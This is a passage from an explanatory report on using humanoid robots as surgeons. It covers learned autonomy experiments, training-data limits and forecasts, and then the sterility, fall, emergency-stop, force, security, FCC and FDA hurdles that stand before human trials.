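The humanoid could in principle carry out a da Vinci procedure. The procedure would supply the target positions for the instrument tip, as the surgeon's handles do now, and the San Diego software would work out the arm movements. In the Seoul experiment, skills transferred across a larger gap, from a surgeon's hands to a pair of robot arms. The team recorded each movement relative to the tool, so the skill did not depend on where the ports were.

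The humanoid would currently be poorly suited to a transferred skill. In bench tests, its tip strayed about 10 mm from the commanded circles, and its arm lagged 156 milliseconds behind the commands. Learned skills depend heavily on timing. In the Seoul team's simulator, the model lifted the appendix safely in 81% of attempts when the team had corrected the delays in its training data. Without the correction, one sensor's readings were about a third of a second out of step with the others, and the success rate fell to 19%. The later adapter for da Vinci instruments would be better suited to a transferred skill because it has a shorter delay and smaller errors.

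The Seoul team tried several ways for its model to process images. Replacing a standard image model with a newer general-purpose one reduced unsafe pushing at the ports from 88% of simulated attempts to 6%. An image model trained specifically on surgery gave no advantage. This supports Yip's view, because it suggests that a robot can learn much about seeing from pictures that have nothing to do with surgery.

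Movement skills learned elsewhere did much worse. The team also adapted GR00T-H, a foundation model for medical robots, but in the simulator it never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. Even practice on dead rabbits brought almost no benefit once the team had enough data from live ones. Yee and colleagues conclude that a model meant to operate on live tissue has to be trained on data from live tissue. They have an interest in that conclusion, since they built a device for collecting such data and several work for a company, Rosota. Another team might also have gotten better results from GR00T-H. But the finding casts doubt on the idea that factory experience will carry over to the operating room.

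The San Diego system also made little use of the humanoid's resemblance to industrial robots. Mounts held the instruments, so skills learned with fingered hands would not have helped the robot operate. Those skills would be more useful to a robot assistant that picks up gauze and passes instruments, which is another argument for Yip's order of events.

### What stands in the way

Krieger said the most challenging part of the work was getting the right training data. SRT-H needed 17 hours of recordings for one part of one operation. Surgeons did about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025, so suitable movements are plentiful, but few are available to researchers. One public collection includes recordings of 99 human gallbladder removals done with the Versius robot, according to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026). Most keyhole surgery is still done by hand,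 so clip-on sensors like those in Seoul could add to the available data.

SRT-H, the Hong Kong system and the Seoul system did not measure how hard they were pulling. The first two used only images, and the Seoul system also used the positions of the instruments. The lack of force measurement doesn't rule out autonomous surgery, since da Vinci surgeons have long judged force mostly by eye. But surgeons know from years of experience how tissue gives way, and a model has to infer this from the images. The problem is likely to be worse for retraction than for clipping, and a humanoid assistant would do a lot of retraction.

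Learning from demonstrations works best for things that happen often, and surgical emergencies are rare. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.6% of gallbladder removals, a collection of 99 operations would contain fewer than one such injury on average, so a robot that learned from it might never have seen a surgeon deal with one. Engineers can stage a missed grasp as often as they like, but staging a torn artery requires a live animal or a very good simulator. The robot's safest response to an unfamiliar situation is to stop and call the surgeon, but it first has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar. The Seoul software's failure with a new endoscope shows how easily that can go wrong.

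**Liability.** With a Level 1 robot, the surgeon makes every movement and the FDA holds the surgeon responsible for the safety of the procedure. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon remains responsible by approving what the robot does. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough at higher levels, where a surgeon might be held responsible for a machine's decision. They also ask who would make sure that a learning system keeps working well. Liability could be harder to assign for a humanoid, because different companies might make the robot, the surgical software and the instruments, and the robot's maker may never have intended it for surgery.

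### Forecasts of robot surgeons

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, wrote on X in April 2025 that robots would surpass good human surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. In the same year, Becker's Hospital Review reported that he expected Tesla's robot to perform "superhuman" surgery.

Liang and colleagues, four of whom are surgeons, cite that report as an example of claims that have drawn public attention to humanoid surgeons. They do not dispute Musk directly, but their robot needed a surgeon for every movement, and the people who used it rated its readiness for patients at 2.5 out of 5. They leave "more autonomous tasks" to future work.

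People who build autonomous surgical systems are also more cautious than Musk. In July 2025, Krieger expected robots to take over suction and holding tissue within a few years, and whole procedures such as gallbladder removal later, much as cars gained automatic braking and parking before they could drive themselves. Yip expects humanoids to help relieve staff shortages eventually, but not in the near future. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree G1 humanoid performs live animal surgery in study* reports an estimate of five to ten years before humanoids could be lead surgeons. This may be a looser version of Chen Jing's estimate that the technology would take *at least* five to ten years to enter the operating room at all.

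Musk's five-year prediction runs until 2030, so nobody can yet say that it is wrong. The field is moving quickly. A learned system cut with electric current in live rabbits only 14 months after SRT-H's work on dead tissue. But to surpass the best surgeons, a robot would have to navigate unfamiliar anatomy and handle complications it caused, and none of these experiments tested either ability. Krieger's forecast is much more modest, and the camera and retraction experiments of 2026 are steps towards it.

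## What is required before a trial on human patients

A surgeon controlled every movement of the San Diego robot, but an unsterile arm, a fall, an overheated motor or an intruder on the network could still harm a patient. The team's simple precautions against some of these hazards were adequate for two supervised operations on pigs but would not be adequate for operations on people.

### Sterility

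Hospitals sterilise reusable metal instruments in an autoclave, a chamber filled with pressurised steam at 121 to 134 °C. According to Liang and colleagues, no current commercial humanoid has parts that can go through an autoclave. In the pig operations, the team put gloves over the robot's arms, and the paper acknowledges that this falls short of the sterile routine that surgery on people requires.

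The lack of autoclavable parts need not prevent sterile surgery, because a da Vinci's arms do not go into an autoclave either. Staff cover them with disposable sterile drapes, and each instrument attaches through a sterile adapter that passes the motors' movement across the drape. A humanoid would need something similar. Its single-use instruments arrive sterile, but engineers would have to redesign the mounts that hold them, which contain a small motor and sit close to the patient.

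Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes, but warn that these must not interfere with the robot's sensors or calibration. The camera in the robot's head has to see the printed markers at the ports, and a fold in the plastic could make a marker appear in the wrong place. The software also assumes a fixed distance between the robot's wrist and the instrument's grip, which a loose adapter would change. Drapes could also make the G1 overheat, because its motors are air-cooled. It sometimes overheated with only gloves over its arms, and a full drape would trap more heat. Vents in the drape could let unsterile air blow towards the patient.

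Infection usually takes days to appear, so results that stop at the end of surgery cannot show whether the gloves prevented it.

### Falling and drifting

The team stood the robot in a harness, which Liang and colleagues describe as a precaution the system could have worked without. But neither operation tested what happens when an unsupported humanoid loses its balance with two instruments inside an abdomen.

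A humanoid robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture, whereas a da Vinci has a heavy base and stays upright even if its power fails. A cable underfoot, a push from a member of staff or a software fault could make the 35 kg humanoid fall on the patient, with its instruments levering against the ports as it fell.

The simplest solution is not to rely on the legs during surgery. Cho and colleagues secured their G1 to a chair for the cadaver operation, and a hospital could lock the robot's trunk to a weighted stand or to the operating table. A robot attached to the table would also move with the patient when an anaesthetist has to tilt the table quickly, for example because the patient's blood pressure drops. If the robot were standing on the floor, its instruments would drag on the abdominal wall.

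Any lock would also need a quick release so that staff could move the robot and start chest compressions if the patient's heart stopped. The G1 is light enough for two people to lift out of the way.

### Stopping with instruments inside a patient

A factory robot's emergency stop typically cuts power to the motors and applies brakes. If a humanoid lacks suitable brakes, cutting the power could make its arms sag and its legs give way, which could injure the patient.

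During pauses in the pig operations, the robot held its instruments still while the team checked the system. That is sensible when the picture is poor or a port position has drifted. But holding still requires working motors, so it does not help much when a motor is overheating or the computer has crashed. Holding still also leaves the instruments' jaws closed on tissue that moves with every breath.

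The surgeon in the cadaver experiment told Cho and colleagues that "an elegant way to abort the operation is the most important aspect". The surgeon also noted a drawback of withdrawing the robot, which is that the operation cannot continue once the robot holding the camera has backed out. A robot that holds the surgical instruments needs an even more careful sequence:

1. The software stops following the surgeon's hands and holds the instrument tips still.
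2. The surgeon checks what the jaws are holding. Opening them is usually right, but not if they are pinching a bleeding vessel shut.
3. The robot straightens the instrument's wrist, which could otherwise catch on tissue or the port.
4. The arm draws the instrument straight out along its shaft.
5. The robot moves away, and a surgeon continues by hand.

The robot needs power and a working controller for each step, so a surgical humanoid would need backups for both. People would also have to be able to remove the instruments if the backups failed. Hand-held instruments could be an advantage then, because an assistant could in principle take one off the mount and keep using it, whereas a da Vinci instrument is of little use without its robot. The mount would have to release the instrument much faster than it does now. Instrument changes typically took three minutes or more, and a patient bleeding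 at 100 ml a minute would lose at least 300 ml in that time.

The surgeon in Cho and colleagues' study also wanted a warning before any fault. Overheating is one of the easier faults to predict, because a motor usually warms up over several minutes and a sensor can track its temperature. The software could display roughly how long an arm can keep working, so that the surgeon has time to finish a step and withdraw.

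Ryan Broderick told Cockerill that humanoid assistants might let a surgeon practise alone where a full team is not available. But if the robot fails while the only surgeon is at the console, nobody can take over at the table until that surgeon has put on a sterile gown and gloves. An early trial would therefore need a second surgeon at the table, ready to operate.

### Force

Liang and colleagues do not describe any system that let the surgeon feel how hard the instruments were pressing. After the excessive pressure in the cadaver experiment, Cho and colleagues proposed letting the operator feel the force, limiting it with software, or studying whether training helps.

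The first two require a way to measure the force, which is difficult when the instrument passes through a port. The shaft acts as a lever. If the robot holds it a distance *a* outside the port and the tip is a distance *b* inside, a sideways force at the tip produces this force at the handle:

force at handle = force at tip × *b* / *a*

With 20 cm of the instrument outside the body and 15 cm inside, as in the earlier example, a sideways pull of 4 newtons on the tissue produces 3 newtons at the handle. If the surgeon pushes the instrument 6 cm deeper, the same pull produces 6 newtons. A sensor in the robot's wrist would therefore give misleading readings unless the software accounted for the depth. It would also pick up friction at the port and the force needed to bend the instrument's tip. A sensor near the tip would avoid most of these problems, but ordinary hand-held instruments do not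 have one.

The port has to balance both forces, so in the first case it presses on the abdominal wall with 7 newtons. The wall can therefore be under more strain than the tissue the surgeon is watching.

A lack of force feedback need not rule out a trial, because surgeons using the da Vinci robot also judge force by eye, although that robot is more predictable. Before a human trial, the San Diego team would need to measure the forces on tissue and set a limit the robot could not exceed. The G1's limited strength is not enough of a safeguard, because its arm can lift about 3 kg, and a pull of that strength could easily tear delicate tissue.

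### Security and privacy

Anyone who broke into the robot's network during an operation could move the instruments or cut off the surgeon's control. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up several Unitree robots, including the G1. The flaw let an attacker within radio range take full control of a robot and use it to attack others nearby. That month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was regularly sending data about its condition to servers in China without telling its user. Unitree responded that it had fixed most of the problems and would release the updates gradually.

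Hospitals would have to protect the robot's software and communications, a reasonable point made in the Fox News article on the pig operations. The article has a headline about privacy but reports no security breach in the experiment. Liang and colleagues do not discuss security.

If the surgeon's console is in the same room as the robot, a hospital could remove much of the risk of hacking by using a wired network with no internet connection and turning off the robot's wireless links. Telesurgery needs an outside connection, so the robot would have to check that each command came from the surgeon's console. ROS2, the messaging software used in San Diego, can encrypt and authenticate messages, but engineers have to turn these features on. The hospital would also have to control what the robot's own camera and microphones recorded, since they could capture patients and staff.

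### US restrictions on foreign humanoids

On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the pig study came out, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. New models of listed equipment generally cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale in the United States, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The agency cites the risk that someone could use such robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely, but the fact sheet does not name Unitree or any other manufacturer.

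The U.S. rule on foreign-made humanoid robots is narrower than PBS's headline, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Owners can keep using their robots, and companies can keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised. The San Diego team can therefore keep working with its G1s.

Improving the robot would be harder. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the FCC will allow software updates that protect users of existing robots until at least 1 January 2029. This waiver does not cover hardware changes, such as the stronger motors, better cooling and sterilisable parts that the pig operations showed were needed. For a new foreign model, the manufacturer would need conditional approval from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense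 Department, and would have to apply by 1 January 2028. Some robots received this approval in September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026).

A robot from an American company could face the same restriction. Sidley explains that a robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. American humanoids are also still scarce. PBS reports that about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. The San Diego team, which is drawn to humanoids by their low price, may therefore have trouble finding an American one that is as cheap.

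Medical robots may be exempt from the rule, because it excludes products regulated under section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers the classification of medical devices. A humanoid designed and sold for surgery would probably qualify for the exemption, but Unitree sells the G1 as a general-purpose robot. A special medical version would lose some of the savings from using the same machine as other buyers.

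Other measures affect what the US government can buy:

- The Pentagon has put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. It has been unable to contract directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.
- The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.
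- A separate bill would bar the government from using Chinese robots, as eWeek's *US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese Robots from Federal Use* (2026) reported in March.

Shanglei Liu's suggestion of using the humanoid on the battlefield would therefore probably require a different robot, at least for American forces.

### Permission from the FDA

The team would almost certainly need an investigational device exemption from the FDA before using the humanoid on a patient in the United States. The FDA requires one for any study of a device that poses a significant risk, and granted one for the operation between Orlando and Angola. A hospital ethics committee also has to approve the study.

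The application has to describe the device, how its makers build it, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to respond. It also allows early feasibility studies, in which researchers try a device on a small number of patients, usually fewer than ten at first, before its design is final. Such a study would suit the humanoid, but the team would still have to show that it had reduced the foreseeable risks as far as it could.

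Liang and colleagues point out that the hand-held instruments already have FDA 510(k) clearance, which the agency gives when a device is as safe and effective as a similar one on the market for the same purpose. That clearance does not cover the instruments when a robot holds them, because the robot can fail in ways that a surgeon's hand cannot. The FDA would assess the whole system, including the headset, the mounts, the software and the console handles, which come from the da Vinci Research Kit. Intuitive supplied the handles for research, not for treating patients.

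Unitree would probably have to cooperate too, since the FDA would want to know how the robot's motors, batteries and built-in software behave when something goes wrong. When telling Li what the operations would prove, a Unitree spokesperson added the condition "if the surgery is true", which suggests the company was not closely involved.

Several international standards set out what the team would have to test. IEC 60601-1 covers the electrical safety of medical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots. ISO 14971 describes how to identify and reduce risks, and IEC 62304 covers medical software. Electrical tests are particularly important because the instruments were bipolar forceps, which pass a current through the tissue between their jaws. The current must not leak through the robot, and electrical noise from the forceps must not disturb the robot's motors or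 sensors.

An ethics committee would also ask how the patients might benefit. For someone who needs an ordinary gallbladder removal in San Diego, a humanoid offers no clear benefit over a surgeon with standard keyhole tools, and it adds risk. The people most likely to benefit live in places without a surgeon, but the first trial would have to be held where surgeons could take over. The team would need to tell the first patients plainly that the operation was a test of the robot and that they should not expect better treatment than they would get from standard surgery.

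### The evidence still needed

Surgeons often use the IDEAL framework to decide what evidence a new operation or device needs next. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A preclinical stage comes before these five.

| Stage | Usual evidence | What it would involve for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Bench, cadaver and animal tests | The pig study and the work that should follow it |
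| 1: Idea | First use on one or a few patients | Easy operations with a second surgeon at the table |
| 2a: Development | A small series by a few surgeons, who report every change they make | Improving the draping, set-up and instruments |
| 2b: Exploration | A larger study by more surgeons | Measuring how quickly surgeons learn and agreeing which patients are suitable |
| 3: Assessment | A comparison with standard treatment, usually a randomised trial | Testing it against ordinary keyhole surgery or a da Vinci |
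| 4: Long-term study | Records of many patients over several years | Looking for rare harms, such as bile duct injuries |

The pig study is part of stage 0 but does not complete it. Much of the remaining safety work does not need live animals. Engineers could cut the robot's power, unplug its network cable and push it off balance while its instruments were inside a model or a cadaver, then check whether the instrument tips moved and how quickly people could remove the instruments.

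The next animal experiments should include several surgeons and a control group. Some of the pigs should also recover from the anaesthetic and live for at least a week or two, as the rabbits in Seoul did, so that the team can look for infections, slipped clips and bile leaks.

The number of operations needed depends on how much risk the team is willing to leave untested. If 30 operations passed without a serious robot fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. After 60, it could be as high as about 6%. Either series would be much more informative than two operations, though neither would establish that the robot was safe enough for routine use.

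Camera-holding robots are further along than humanoids. Cho and colleagues cite a 2026 study of surgeons operating without a human assistant, and the study's paper classifies it as stage 2a. A humanoid's first trial would also be easier to justify if the robot held the camera than if it cut around a bile duct.

### Estimates of when it might happen

The pig study's researchers have not given a date for a trial on human patients. According to UC San Diego's summary, Michael Yip's 2025 article ruled out only the near future. The university's July 2026 announcement gives no timetable. Liu predicted rapid progress to Cockerill later that month but named no year.

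Chen Jing gave Li the clearest estimate on 12 July 2026, of at least five to ten years, which means 2031 to 2036 at the earliest. Chen also said that humanoids could enter the operating room "directly with proper adaptation", but that adaptation, which includes new mounts, drapes, motors and safety systems, is most of the work.

Li does not say whether Chen meant the first patient or routine use, and the two could be years apart. Surgeons first used a da Vinci prototype on patients in 1997, but the FDA did not clear the robot for general keyhole surgery until 2000. An early feasibility study needs only a few patients, so a humanoid could hold a camera in a human operation before 2031 if a team worked out how to keep the robot sterile and stop it safely.
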